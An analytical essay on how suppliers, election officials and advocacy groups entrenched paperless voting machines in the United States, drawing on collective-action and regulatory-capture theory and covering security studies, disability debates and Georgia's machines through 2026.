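# How a technology's beneficiaries entrench it against oversight: voting machines, election authorities and lessons for AI

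## How those who gain from a technology come to protect it

A technology or arrangement is entrenched when it has become hard to change, even if evidence appears that would have stopped its adoption. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have found entrenchment in pensions, tariffs, freight rules and typewriter keyboards, and each discipline has explained part of it. Voting machines are an unusually clear case. A government buys them, often from one of a few private suppliers, for the elections that decide who governs next. The officials who chose the machines usually also run them and answer for their failures, so an election authority (the commission, court, council, board or ministry that runs elections) can end up buying, operating and judging the same equipment.

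People can defend such a system honestly and for different reasons. A supplier wants the next contract. An official may want a fast count and a quiet election night, while a campaigner for blind voters may want a machine that a blind person can use alone. Together they form a protective coalition, meaning the groups that defend a technology against oversight, whether for money, convenience, power or principle. Some of them are incumbents, meaning either politicians and parties in office or suppliers already in place, and these two kinds of incumbent can have quite different reasons to resist change.

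### Large stakes in few hands

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest may not act on it, contrary to a common assumption. When a group wins something for all its members, the idle members benefit as much as the active ones, and in a large group one person's effort changes almost nothing. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others. Since the others reason the same way, the group may never act, even if all its members want the same thing.

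Suppose a government is about to sign a contract for voting machines that is worth $100 million to one supplier and costs 50 million voters $2 each. If $5 million of lobbying raises the supplier's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the expected gain is $10 million, twice what the supplier spent. A voter who dislikes the contract has $2 at stake. If a letter to a legislator had one chance in a million of deciding the matter, the expected return on writing it would be two ten-thousandths of a cent. The voters could outspend the supplier by giving 11 cents each, but each of them does best when the others pay. If the contract cost each voter $3 instead, the public would lose $150 million so that the supplier could gain $100 million, yet no single voter would have a noticeably better reason to write the letter.

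Olson called a firm in the supplier's position a "group of one" because it keeps everything that its lobbying wins. The incentive to lobby weakens as the group grows. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that in a group of ten identical members, each keeps a tenth of what its own effort brings to the group, and in a group of a million, each keeps a millionth.

Large groups do sometimes organise, usually because they offer members something that outsiders cannot get. Olson's example was the American Medical Association, which helped doctors defend against malpractice suits and gave them a journal they needed. Its political power was a by-product of those services. Associations of election officials, which exist largely for training and shared practice, plausibly work the same way. That would help explain how a coalition protecting a technology gains members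 who have no share in the supplier's profit.

Olson thought the advantage of business lies in narrow matters. On broad national questions, the business community is itself a large group and has the usual trouble organising. The purchase of voting machines is a very narrow matter, so the advantage applies there. But Olson conceded that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic and religious groups, and it has a similar problem with the campaign against paperless voting. Many of the campaigners were computer scientists and volunteers with no financial stake in the result, and the theory predicts that such people would not take part.

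### Rules that suit the industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. They often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

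Stigler's main example was trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and they were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Road quality explained only some of the differences between states' limits, which suggested that the limits did more than protect the roads. Stigler found that they were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. The rules in Texas and Louisiana plainly favoured the railways. A truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving a single station could carry 14,000.

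The equivalent for voting machines would be a certification standard written around the models already on sale. It would shut out newcomers while looking like a safety measure, and it might well be a good one.

Writers now call this argument capture, meaning that a body meant to oversee an interest comes to serve it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Writing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Cary Coglianese criticized the article's sweeping "as a rule" and its thin statistics, which Stigler himself admitted were crude. Within about a decade, the United States had also dismantled much of its entry and price regulation in trucking and airlines, the industries from which Stigler had drawn his examples. His theory, which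 explains why incumbent suppliers obtain protection, does not readily explain this loss.

Scholars still apply the capture argument to new fields, as Dickinson (2026) does with AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, but capture is much easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that people allege capture far more often than they show it. Typically, someone notices that a rule helps an industry and infers that the industry obtained it. Carpenter and Moss argued that an accuser should first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

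Showing that a supplier has captured an election authority requires finding out what the authority's staff knew about a machine when they chose or kept it. Useful evidence would include a specification containing the supplier's own drafting, or a decision that went against the authority's technical advice soon after the supplier intervened. A comparison with similar authorities that the supplier left alone would be better still. A campaign donation, or an official later taking a job with the supplier, shows little more than an opportunity for influence. More ordinary explanations also need to be ruled out, such as a legal deadline, a lack of money, or an honest belief that the machines were fine. An authority may also defend its machines out of pride or convenience with no supplier pushing it, in which case it is part of the protective coalition but has not been captured.

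### Why leaving gets harder

A technology can become hard to give up even without lobbying. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained this through increasing returns, a process in which each step along a path makes another more likely because the benefits of staying on it grow relative to those of leaving.

Pierson borrowed an illustration from mathematics. A large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is always red's share of the balls in the urn. The first draw matters a lot because it moves that share from a half to either two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, split evenly, drawing a red one moves the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. Each run settles on a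 stable mixture that nobody can predict in advance, and neither colour is inherently better.

A county that buys touchscreens goes through something similar. It rents storage for them, trains poll workers on them, writes its procedures around them and gets its voters used to them. Ten years later, a rival system has to be enough better to justify doing all that again. Still, the costs of exit that rise in Pierson's account don't make switching impossible. The urn model also leaves out public failures, which can make everybody reconsider at once.

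In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish two ways people create such costs. Formal entrenchment uses rules that block change, such as a statute that forbids its own repeal or a requirement for a supermajority. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and changes who has power, or what a change would cost. They borrow an example from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in which a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good but may not pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority can let cyclists back in, but it must pay for new paths. A county that scraps its ballot scanners when it buys touchscreens also makes it more expensive to switch back, whether or not anyone intended it.

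A policy can also shift power by strengthening the people who benefit from it. Older Americans were not a strong political force before Social Security, the public pension scheme, gave them benefits to defend and the means to organise. President Franklin Roosevelt, who created the scheme, boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Levinson and Sachs also count it as functional entrenchment when politicians move a decision to a body that is friendlier to them.

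Not every durable arrangement is entrenched. Laws against homicide last because almost everyone still wants them, and Levinson and Sachs do not call that entrenchment. On their account, Social Security is entrenched only if a present majority would not enact it again in its current form and an organised group keeps that majority from getting its way. By a similar test, a voting machine is not entrenched if an election authority that owned no machines, and knew what people know today, would buy it.

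Voters can judge whether a touchscreen is quick and easy to read, but they cannot see whether it counted their vote correctly, so their approval is good evidence of its convenience but not of its accuracy. Entrenchment is not always bad. Constitutions entrench rights on purpose, and a legal requirement for paper ballots that a temporary majority could not repeal would also be entrenchment.

### Collingridge's dilemma

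Timing makes this worse. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of economic and social life that it is extremely difficult to control. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control". More caution at the start would not solve it, because many effects become evident only once people have deployed a technology widely and built other things around it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains.

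Collingridge advised giving up on perfect foresight and making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. That requires keeping alternatives available. A voting system therefore needs a record that people can check against the machine's total, so that mistakes are cheap to find, and a short contract and another working way to vote, so that they are cheap to correct. These safeguards cost money up front and will look wasteful in a year when nothing goes wrong.

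### What each kind of equipment leaves behind

How quickly anyone can discover a mistake depends on what remains after the voter has gone home.

| Equipment | How it takes the vote | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-counted paper | The voter marks a ballot and people count it | The ballots |
| Lever machine | Levers advance mechanical counters | Totals on the counters |
| Punch card | The voter punches holes and a machine reads the card | The cards |
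| Optical scan | The voter marks a ballot and a scanner reads it | The ballots |
| Paperless machine | A computer stores the vote in its own memory | That memory |
| Paperless machine with an added printer | The computer stores the vote and prints it for the voter to check | The memory and the paper trail |
| Ballot-marking device | A touchscreen prints a ballot, which a separate scanner counts | The printed ballots |

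Specialists call the paperless machine a direct-recording electronic machine, or DRE. In India and elsewhere the paper trail goes by the initials VVPAT.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machine (DRE) Controversy*, a 2007 briefing for American legislators, compared paperless machines to the old lever machines. On both, the voter's choices disappear from the face of the machine when the vote is cast, and the voter never sees the record that is counted. But someone rigging lever machines had to tamper with them one at a time, while someone rigging paperless machines would only have to insert malicious code into the software once, before officials load it onto every machine.

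The same briefing also reported evidence in the defenders' favor. Paperless machines were then the only equipment that people generally agreed met the federal requirement to let disabled voters vote privately and independently. Most reported failures came from human error, and there was no substantiated case of anyone hacking such machines to change an election. But the briefing also noted that some observers thought tampering with this software would be especially hard to detect, so the lack of substantiated cases is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

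Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack of the American standards agency NIST turned that worry into a definition in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. Software errors may still corrupt a count, but it must be possible to discover that the result is wrong. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if the law lets officials use the paper records to correct the result. They call it weakly software-independent if the records can only reveal that something went wrong, in which case the remedy may be a new election.

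In the later published version, *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) imagined someone who could secretly replace all the software in a voting system with their own, and asked whether they could change who wins without fear of detection. They could with a paperless machine, but with optical scan they would have to hope that nobody counted the ballots by hand.

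People sometimes fail to count paper ballots, and software independence does not require them to. Rivest considers an optical scan system software-independent even in an election with no audit, because anyone entitled to inspect the ballots can still do so. Auditability requires more. People independent of the operator must be able to check a result against a record that the technology could not have altered unnoticed. They need access and a method, such as a risk-limiting audit, which is a hand check of randomly drawn ballots with a set maximum chance of letting a wrong outcome stand. Paper printed by a machine is good evidence only if enough voters read it before they leave. Rivest assumed that they would, but acknowledged that the assumption might prove false in practice. A blind voter may have to rely on more software to read the paper back.

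Election officials often answer such worries by pointing to their tests. Before an election, they feed known votes into a machine and check its totals. This catches many honest mistakes, but it cannot prove how the software will behave on election day. A machine may handle thousands of ballot layouts, and no affordable test covers every combination of layout, voter behaviour and load. Rivest and Wack cited a machine that held about 3,000 votes when people expected it to hold 10,000. It would have passed a test with a few hundred votes. Some machines even used different software for tests than for the election.

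Malicious code is even harder to catch, because it can be written to work correctly whenever it detects signs of a test. It could check the date, for example, and start moving votes only on election day. Officials can respond with parallel testing, in which they set some machines aside on election day and cast scripted votes on them. Rivest replied that an accomplice among the real voters might activate the code with a signal, perhaps an odd sequence of touches, that the machines under test would never receive. Checking that a machine runs its certified software is not enough either, since certified software can contain errors. And if a parallel test does find a fault, it cannot show whether the fault changed the result. Rivest drew a maxim from these problems: "Verify the election results, not the voting system."

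### Five questions for any voting system

The theory and the engineering meet in five questions.

1. Who gains? Olson's arithmetic directs attention to whoever has a large stake and few partners, usually a supplier. Officials can gain convenience, and a party in office can gain control.

2. Who joins in defending the system? Allies may have no financial interest at all. Their reasons matter, because a group that came for the sake of disabled voters may leave once another machine serves those voters as well.

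3. What stays out of view? In 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service, American manufacturers demanded confidentiality agreements from anyone who wanted to acquire a machine, and the public could not see detailed certification results. Contracts and fault reports can stay hidden too.

4. What independent record exists? A second copy in the same machine's memory does not count, because the software that corrupted one copy could have corrupted both. Paper counts if voters could check it and if someone outside the election authority can get at it.

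5. Who can remove it? A technology is removable when someone has the legal power, the money and a working substitute needed to stop using it. A court may have the power and no budget. A county may have both and still be unable to act before the next election, because it sold its scanners years ago.

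## Paperless touchscreens in the United States, 2002 to 2008

In November 2000 the American presidency depended on Florida, where George W. Bush led Al Gore by a few hundred votes out of nearly six million. Many Florida counties used punch cards, and officials spent weeks examining them by eye because a half-detached scrap of paper might or might not be a vote. The Supreme Court stopped the recount in December. *Election Technology and the Voting Experience in 2008* (Stewart 2009) reports that researchers at Caltech and MIT later estimated that up to two million votes nationwide had been lost because of faulty machines and confusing ballots.

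Congress responded in October 2002 with the Help America Vote Act, which authorised $3.86 billion to improve elections. Every state with punch-card or lever machines took the act's money for replacing them, on the condition that it get rid of them. The act also required every polling place to have, from January 1, 2006, at least one machine on which a disabled voter could vote alone and in secret.

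The accessibility rule had little to do with Florida. The state's task force on the recount left disability access for later study, and Republicans in the House of Representatives twice voted down stronger language on it. In *What Hath HAVA Wrought?*, the MIT political scientist Charles Stewart (2011) traces the rule to Senator Christopher Dodd, whose sister was blind. Dodd, a Democrat, chaired the Senate committee that handled election law only because Senator Jim Jeffords had left the Republican Party in May 2001, which gave the Democrats the majority. Stewart finds it easy to imagine that the rule would have failed if Jeffords had stayed.

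Only paperless machines clearly met the rule at the time, so nearly every county expected to buy at least one per precinct. A county that kept paper for other voters would have to run two systems, and many officials found it simpler to buy touchscreens for everyone. The number of Americans voting on electronic machines rose from 11.3 million in 2000 to 39.8 million in 2008. Only 11% of the counties that switched to such machines in the 1990s had been using paper of some kind, compared with 60% of those that switched after 2000.

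Scanned paper ballots would have fixed Florida's punch-card problem and left paper records to recount. Counties that replaced punch cards with optical scanners cut the share of ballots with no valid vote for president by 0.71 percentage points on average, and counties that bought electronic machines did about equally well. Stewart counts the fight over electronic voting among the act's unintended consequences.

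### The suppliers

Four companies sold most of the machines. Diebold, an Ohio manufacturer of cash machines, entered the business in January 2002 by buying a voting-machine firm. Its main rivals were Election Systems & Software (ES&S) of Nebraska, Sequoia of California and Hart InterCivic of Texas. *The Business of Elections* (2004), a briefing from the nonpartisan research project electionline.org, totaled the donations that the companies, their executives and their directors made to the two parties between 2001 and early 2004.

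| Supplier | To Republicans | To Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold | $409,170 | $2,500 |
| ES&S | $21,900 | $24,550 |
| Sequoia | $3,500 | $18,500 |
| Hart InterCivic | $3,750 | $2,500 |

In a 2003 fundraising letter, Diebold's chief executive, Walden O'Dell, promised to help "deliver" Ohio's electoral votes to President Bush, which made the company's political donations notorious. But the briefing on the industry's donations found no overall lean towards one party, and Diebold's donations did not match where it won contracts. The company and its executives gave heavily in Ohio, where few counties were about to change machines, and gave nothing in Maryland or Georgia, which both bought Diebold systems for the whole state. Most of Diebold's revenue came from cash machines, and many of the donors had no part in running the elections business. In June 2004 the company banned political gifts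 by executives who oversaw that business.

Suppliers stood to gain more from a ballot measure in California. In March 2002 Californians approved Proposition 41, which allowed the state to borrow $200 million to replace old voting equipment, with 51.6% of the vote. The two largest donors to the campaign for it were Sequoia, which gave $100,000, and ES&S, which gave $50,000. Together they spent less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar of public money that the measure made available. They still had to compete for the contracts, and the measure might have passed without them, but their donations illustrate Olson's arithmetic well.

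Donations to individual politicians were less reliable. ES&S gave $20,000 in 2002 to Kevin Shelley, who was running for secretary of state, California's chief election official, and Sequoia gave him $2,000. Once in office, Shelley demanded paper trails and in 2004 blocked every touchscreen in the state until counties met new security conditions. Diebold also failed to win over the election board in Licking County, Ohio, where it had a factory. When the board leaned towards Sequoia, Diebold sent hundreds of letters to local business people asking them to intervene, but the board still chose Sequoia.

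Suppliers also hired lobbyists in 21 states, as well as people whom officials already knew. Sequoia hired the press secretary of Bill Jones, Shelley's predecessor, and later hired Jones himself as a consultant. In Florida, Sandra Mortham, a former secretary of state, lobbied for ES&S and for the state's association of counties at the same time. The association endorsed ES&S touchscreens, though Mortham denied any part in that decision. These connections show that suppliers had easy access to the people who chose the machines, but they do not prove capture.

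By the summer of 2003 the companies also needed to repair their reputation. In July, computer scientists had released a damaging study of Diebold's software. In August, the Information Technology Association of America, a trade association, offered the companies a joint publicity plan. *Pay No Attention to The Men Behind the Curtain* (Harris and Allen, 2004) reprints the draft. It listed "positive public perception" second among nine goals and better security fifth. Another goal was to "reduce substantially the level and amount of criticism from computer scientists". For $200,000 or more on top of annual dues, the association would also "re-engineer" security standards and certification. Stigler's theory would lead us to expect an industry to spend its money this way.

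The draft was a sales pitch, so it is better evidence of what the association thought suppliers wanted than of what they later did. But six suppliers did form a council within the association in December 2003. In its first six months the council mostly issued statements, including one that called the controversy over paperless machines "more rhetoric than reality".

Allen listened in on a conference call about the plan and described it with Harris, a leading campaigner against the machines. On their account, the head of the Election Center, a nonprofit that trains election officials, seems to have helped arrange the call. He told the suppliers that the center would then have to step back because it was still doing "quasi-regulatory" work for the association of state election directors.

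The center and the suppliers stayed on good terms. At the center's August 2004 conference in Washington for officials from across the country, Diebold paid for the welcoming reception, Sequoia co-sponsored a dinner cruise on the Potomac and ES&S agreed to pay for the closing lunch, according to *Diebold Wines and Dines Officials*, an opinion column in The Nation. The several days that the suppliers had with their customers may have mattered more than the hospitality, which is unlikely to have changed many minds. The critics' main demand, paper trails, was unpopular at the event, and one person in the audience said that officials applauded a congressman who dismissed the idea.

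### The officials who bought the machines

Election officials had good reasons of their own to like touchscreens. The machines would not let anyone vote for two candidates for the same office, and officials no longer had to examine punch cards by eye to decide how someone had voted. The machines could also display a ballot in several languages, accept late changes to it and produce totals soon after the polls closed.

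Once a state had paid for the machines, it also had an investment to defend. By March 2006 Maryland had spent $90 million on Diebold touchscreens, and its governor had announced that he no longer trusted them. Legislators proposed leasing optical scanners and ballot-marking devices for a year, at a cost of about $11 million. Capital News Service reported that opponents said the state could not change systems before the September elections and would be throwing away good equipment. The worry about time was reasonable, but the complaint about waste was weaker, because the $90 million had already been spent however the legislature voted. But for the people who had approved the purchase, scrapping the machines meant admitting that it had been a mistake.

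Some officials did more than defend their budgets. Mischelle Townsend, a Sequoia customer who ran elections in Riverside County, California, became one of the country's best-known defenders of paperless voting. She sued Shelley over the state's restrictions and dropped the case in July 2004.

Santa Clara, another California county that bought from Sequoia, negotiated a 2003 contract that obliged the company to supply 5,500 printers at no extra cost if the state ever required a paper trail. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the county could not know whether it would need the printers and made sure beforehand that changing course would be cheap.

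### A secret ballot for blind voters

On older equipment, a blind voter usually had to tell another person their choices. A touchscreen with headphones and a keypad let many blind people cast a secret vote for the first time in their lives. Their organisations had worked for years to achieve this, and had good reason to be suspicious when sighted experts proposed to replace the machines.

Two of the largest disability groups, the National Federation of the Blind and the American Association of People with Disabilities, opposed Maryland's paper-trail bill. The Federation's representative called paper trails "anti-disability voting" and denied that they made elections more secure. He also objected to the proposed substitute, the AutoMARK, a ballot-marking device that ES&S sold. The Federation did not consider it accessible and said it could not handle ballots of more than one page, a claim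 ES&S called false.

Paper ballots created a difficulty for voters who could not use their hands. *Access vs. Integrity*, an article in the wheelchair users' magazine New Mobility, quotes a United Spinal Association lawyer who pointed out that somebody has to carry the printed ballot from the marking device to the scanner. If the voter can't, a poll worker will, and may see the vote. United Spinal stayed neutral on a 2007 bill in Congress that would have required paper everywhere. The American Association of People with Disabilities fought the bill, and its chief lobbyist, Jim Dickson, predicted that officials would buy secure machines first and accessible ones years later, if ever.

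Critics thought money explained these positions. Diebold had paid the Federation $1 million, which a *New York Times* editorial in June 2004 described as a troubling "gift". PR Watch's *Disabled Rights vs Verified Votes?* objected that the *Times* had mischaracterised a legal settlement, since the Federation had sued Diebold under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Capital News Service described the payment as a grant made in 2001 to settle a suit over cash machines that blind customers could not use.

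The settlement account is more specific and gives a reason for the payment unrelated to elections. The Federation added that it received the money before Diebold entered the election industry. The payment did precede Diebold's formal takeover of the voting-machine firm in January 2002, but newspapers were already reporting the planned purchase in June 2001, so the payment and the purchase may have been closer together than the Federation's answer suggests. Either way, the payment cannot show that Diebold bought the Federation's opinion. The Federation wanted both cash machines and voting machines to have audio for blind people, and it would probably have wanted paperless touchscreens without the $1 million.

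The American Association of People with Disabilities had also taken money from voting machine suppliers. The *Times* put the amount at $26,000, and the association's head put it at $6,000. New Mobility reported that Dickson told one news outlet in April 2004 that the group had taken no money from voting companies, then told the *Times* in June that it had. The group later promised never to accept such money again. The sums were small, but the changing answers made it easy for opponents to dismiss the group's argument about access without answering it.

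The two groups did not represent every disabled voter. Bob Kerr of the American Council of the Blind of Maryland had tested voting machines professionally and favoured paper trails. The president of a Maryland association of guide dog users said that the bill's opponents were not promoting "good blindness policy".

The disagreement reached court in Volusia County, Florida, the only county in the state that still refused to buy accessible machines. Officials there doubted the security of paperless touchscreens and wanted to wait for a machine with a paper trail. In 2005 the Federation sued to make the county buy touchscreens. A federal judge ruled against the Federation that July, finding that neither Florida law nor the Americans with Disabilities Act required paperless machines. The Federation appealed and asked for the machines in time for an October election. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,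 a digital-rights group, announced in *Case Puts Security and Auditability at Risk in the Next Election* that it had filed a brief on the county's side. A local disability group joined the brief. Its president, David Dixon, who was blind, called the paperless machines "simply the wrong approach".

A year later the National Federation of the Blind's press release *Volusia County Voters Get Accessible Machines* (2006) credited the lawsuit with forcing the county to act and left out the ruling against the Federation. The federal deadline of January 2006, which had passed by then, was probably also part of the reason. The county put one Diebold touchscreen with audio in each precinct and let other voters continue marking paper ballots. Blind voters could vote on their own, and most of the county's votes could still be recounted by hand.

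The accessibility rule's national effect on access is hard to establish because nobody measured access properly before and after. Florida counted votes on its accessible touchscreens separately. In 2008 it recorded 6,921 such votes out of 8.5 million cast, fewer than one per precinct, in a state where about 2.8% of adults had a visual disability. A secret ballot still had value for the people who got one, but such low use suggests that the rule's largest effect was on everyone else, who voted on paperless machines because their counties had bought them for all voters.

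### What turned opinion

The first serious challenge to paperless touchscreens came from outside the election business. Diebold had left source code for its touchscreen on a public website, where campaigners found it. Tadayoshi Kohno and three colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined the code in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), first released in July 2003. They found that a voter could counterfeit the smart card that activated the machine and vote many times. The programmers had also written a single fixed encryption key into the software, so anyone who learned the key could attack every machine that used it. Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored the people and procedures surrounding a real election.

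One of the researchers, Avi Rubin, sat on the advisory board of VoteHere, a voting software company, and held stock options in it until August 2003. But other experts could check the findings against the same code without trusting him.

In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* (2006), the Princeton computer scientists Ariel Feldman, Alex Halderman and Edward Felten described how they took a machine apart and wrote software that moved votes from one candidate to another. The software altered the machine's counters, logs and backup records to match, so that anyone inspecting the memory would find nothing wrong. Someone alone with the machine for about a minute could install it. They also built a virus that spread between machines on the memory cards that officials used to load ballots and collect results. Diebold said that the machine's security software was two generations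 old. That might limit which machines were open to this particular attack, but a paperless machine's records could still all be false even if they agreed with one another.

Two months later, Vern Buchanan, a Republican, won a Florida seat in Congress by 369 votes, while about 18,000 people who voted on Sarasota County's ES&S touchscreens had no recorded vote in that race. That was roughly 15% of the county's touchscreen voters, compared with less than 3% of those who voted by mail on paper. A state-appointed team of computer scientists read the source code and found security holes but no fault that would explain the missing votes. Federal investigators later tested machines and didn't find one either. The political scientist Laurin Frisina and colleagues (2008), in *Ballot Formats, Touchscreens, and Undervotes*, blamed the ballot layout. The race for Congress shared a screen with the much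 more prominent race for governor, and many voters seem to have overlooked it. Other Florida counties had similar losses in the race for attorney general when they put it under the race for governor.

So the machines may have recorded exactly what people touched. Confusing layouts can lose votes on paper too, as Florida had learned in 2000. But Sarasota had no paper ballots that officials could check to see whether the 18,000 voters with no recorded vote in the race had left it blank or made marks that a scanner missed. Florida's legislature voted the next year to put most voters back on paper.

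California's new secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the broadest investigation in 2007, asking the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. Separate teams read the source code, attacked the machines and tested their accessibility. The teams that attacked the machines got past the security of all three systems. County officials and suppliers complained that the testers had time, access and documents that no real attacker would have. This was partly true, although an insider might have had much the same. The accessibility testers found that none of the systems met the existing requirements for disabled voters. That August, Bowen limited Diebold's and Sequoia's touchscreens to one per polling place, the minimum the accessibility rule required.

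The studies swayed some members of the coalition more than others. Suppliers kept selling the machines, and some disability groups still fought paper requirements. But by 2007 a majority of states had passed laws requiring some kind of paper record, and the National Disability Rights Network, a large federation of legal advocates, had stopped opposing them. Its spokesperson told New Mobility that the network lacked the expertise to judge security and would concentrate on making the paper accessible. In 2008, for the first time, fewer counties used electronic machines than at the previous federal election.

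Security research was one of several reasons for removing paperless touchscreens. Ballot-marking devices gave disability groups an alternative to request, and distrust of the touchscreens was strongest among liberals who were already angry about the 2000 election. Stewart adds that counties accustomed to paper had never been comfortable with the change, whereas those coming from lever machines minded less. The congressional bill to require paper nationwide never became law, so it was mostly states and counties that removed the machines, often only a few years after buying them.

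### Whether touchscreens helped President Bush

O'Dell's letter and the lack of paper records convinced many Democrats that touchscreens had helped President Bush win reelection in 2004. An electronic count in Columbus, Ohio, seemed to confirm this when it gave Bush 4,258 votes in a precinct where only 638 people had voted. Officials corrected the total, but a less obvious error might have gone unnoticed.

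In *Does Voting Technology Affect Election Outcomes?*, the economists Card and Moretti (2005) compared county results across the country. Between 2000 and 2004, Bush's share of the two-party vote rose by 3.2 percentage points in the average county with touchscreens and by 1.8 points elsewhere. After they adjusted for each county's voting trend since 1996, the gap was between 1.2 and 2.7 points, enough to have decided the election.

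But the two sets of counties already differed, with 78% of the touchscreen counties in the South and only 38% of the others. Card and Moretti therefore compared counties within the same state and adjusted for past votes, race, income, religion and other factors. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points, which was barely statistically significant but could still have mattered in a very close state.

They then looked at motive and opportunity. Someone rigging machines for Bush would have had the most to gain in swing states and the best opportunity where a Republican ran elections, so if rigging explained the gap, it should have been wider in those places. The gap was about 0.6 points narrower in swing states, and having a Republican secretary of state made no clear difference. Florida's touchscreen counties also showed no extra gain for Bush.

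Card and Moretti suggested turnout as a more innocent explanation. Fewer people voted in counties that adopted touchscreens, especially those with many Hispanic residents, who tended to vote Democratic. Counties with more Hispanic residents were also more likely to adopt the machines, particularly in swing states. The economists thought this might reflect a deliberate effort to influence elections, but calculated that its effect on the result was small.

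This is good evidence against a national scheme to help the party in office. It is weaker evidence about any single place, since the method could not detect cheating in one or two counties. The finding also makes partisan advantage a poor explanation of why paperless machines lasted. Suppliers wanted sales, officials wanted quiet elections and blind voters wanted privacy, and these motives were enough to keep the machines in use without any vote theft. Because the machines left no paper ballots, two economists had to infer from county averages what a hand count of a few thousand ballots could have shown directly.

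### Paper records and vote-switching claims in 2026

Paperless voting has since almost disappeared from the United States. In 2008 about 30% of voters used electronic machines, some of which had printers by then. About 12% still voted without paper around 2019, when Georgia replaced its paperless machines, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In *United in Security*, Adler, McIsaac and colleagues (2026) expected 96% of voters in the 2026 midterm elections to have a paper record they could check, leaving about 4% without one.

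Suspicion of touchscreens lasted longer than the paperless machines. In October 2026 voters in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas, most of them Democrats, posted that touchscreens had selected Republicans against their wishes. Stella Parton, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton, made the best-known complaint, saying that she had to correct her vote three times near Nashville. Tennessee officials concluded that she had most likely been touching the wrong part of the screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*). Officials elsewhere blamed stray touches and badly calibrated screens, and said that complaints were no more common than in earlier years (Associated Press, 2026, *Reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging*). *Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues* (Constan, 2026)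 also found no evidence of deliberate switching.

When a ballot scanner malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York, on Election Day, people online instead baselessly accused Democrats or their allies of suppressing Republican votes (Associated Press, *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting*, 2026).

Officials and suppliers were vouching for their own equipment, much as they had in 2004. But most of the counties with complaints used ES&S ballot-marking devices, which usually print a record for the voter to read before the vote is counted. A voter who finds the wrong name on it can ask for a new ballot, and in most places officials later count a sample of these records by hand.

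## Georgia's failure to replace its voting machines, 2002 to 2026

Georgia was the first American state to put paperless touchscreen voting machines in every county and one of the last to give them up. It then bought touchscreens that print a paper ballot. Computer scientists wanted these replaced because they had found flaws in them, and supporters of President Donald Trump wanted them gone because they wrongly believed the machines had been used to steal the 2020 election. In 2024 the legislature banned the way the machines count votes, but Georgians used them again in November 2026.

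### The Diebold contract

Florida's recount alarmed Georgia's secretary of state, Cathy Cox, because an even larger share of Georgia's ballots in 2000 had no valid vote for president, about 3.5% compared with 2.9% in Florida. In 2002 Diebold won a $54 million contract to supply the whole state, and Cox, a Democrat, had the machines running by November. Legislators also repealed a requirement that year that electronic voting machines keep an independent audit trail of each vote. Diebold's machines were paperless and probably could not have met it.

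Diebold's lobbyist was a former Georgia official. In 2006 a bill to require a paper record of every vote failed after the state's elections director, Kathy Rogers, opposed it. Rogers later went to work for the supplier ES&S. Techdirt's *Revolving Doors And Regulatory Capture Are Ensuring E-Voting Remains An Insecure Mess*, which summarises a New Yorker article, treats this history as regulatory capture. The history suggests capture, but election officials across the country who never worked for a supplier also opposed paper trails. Georgia's Supreme Court also upheld the machines in 2009, partly because anyone who distrusted them could vote by mail on paper.

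### *Curling v. Raffensperger*

In August 2016 a security researcher, Logan Lamb, found that a server at Kennesaw State University, which prepared Georgia's elections under contract, was open to the internet. He could download the registration records of more than six million voters, along with passwords that election workers used. In July 2017 a group of voters, including Donna Curling, and a small nonprofit, the Coalition for Good Governance, sued to end paperless voting. Technicians at the university wiped the server a few days later. The university described this as routine, and the FBI had already made a copy, but the timing hurt the state's credibility.

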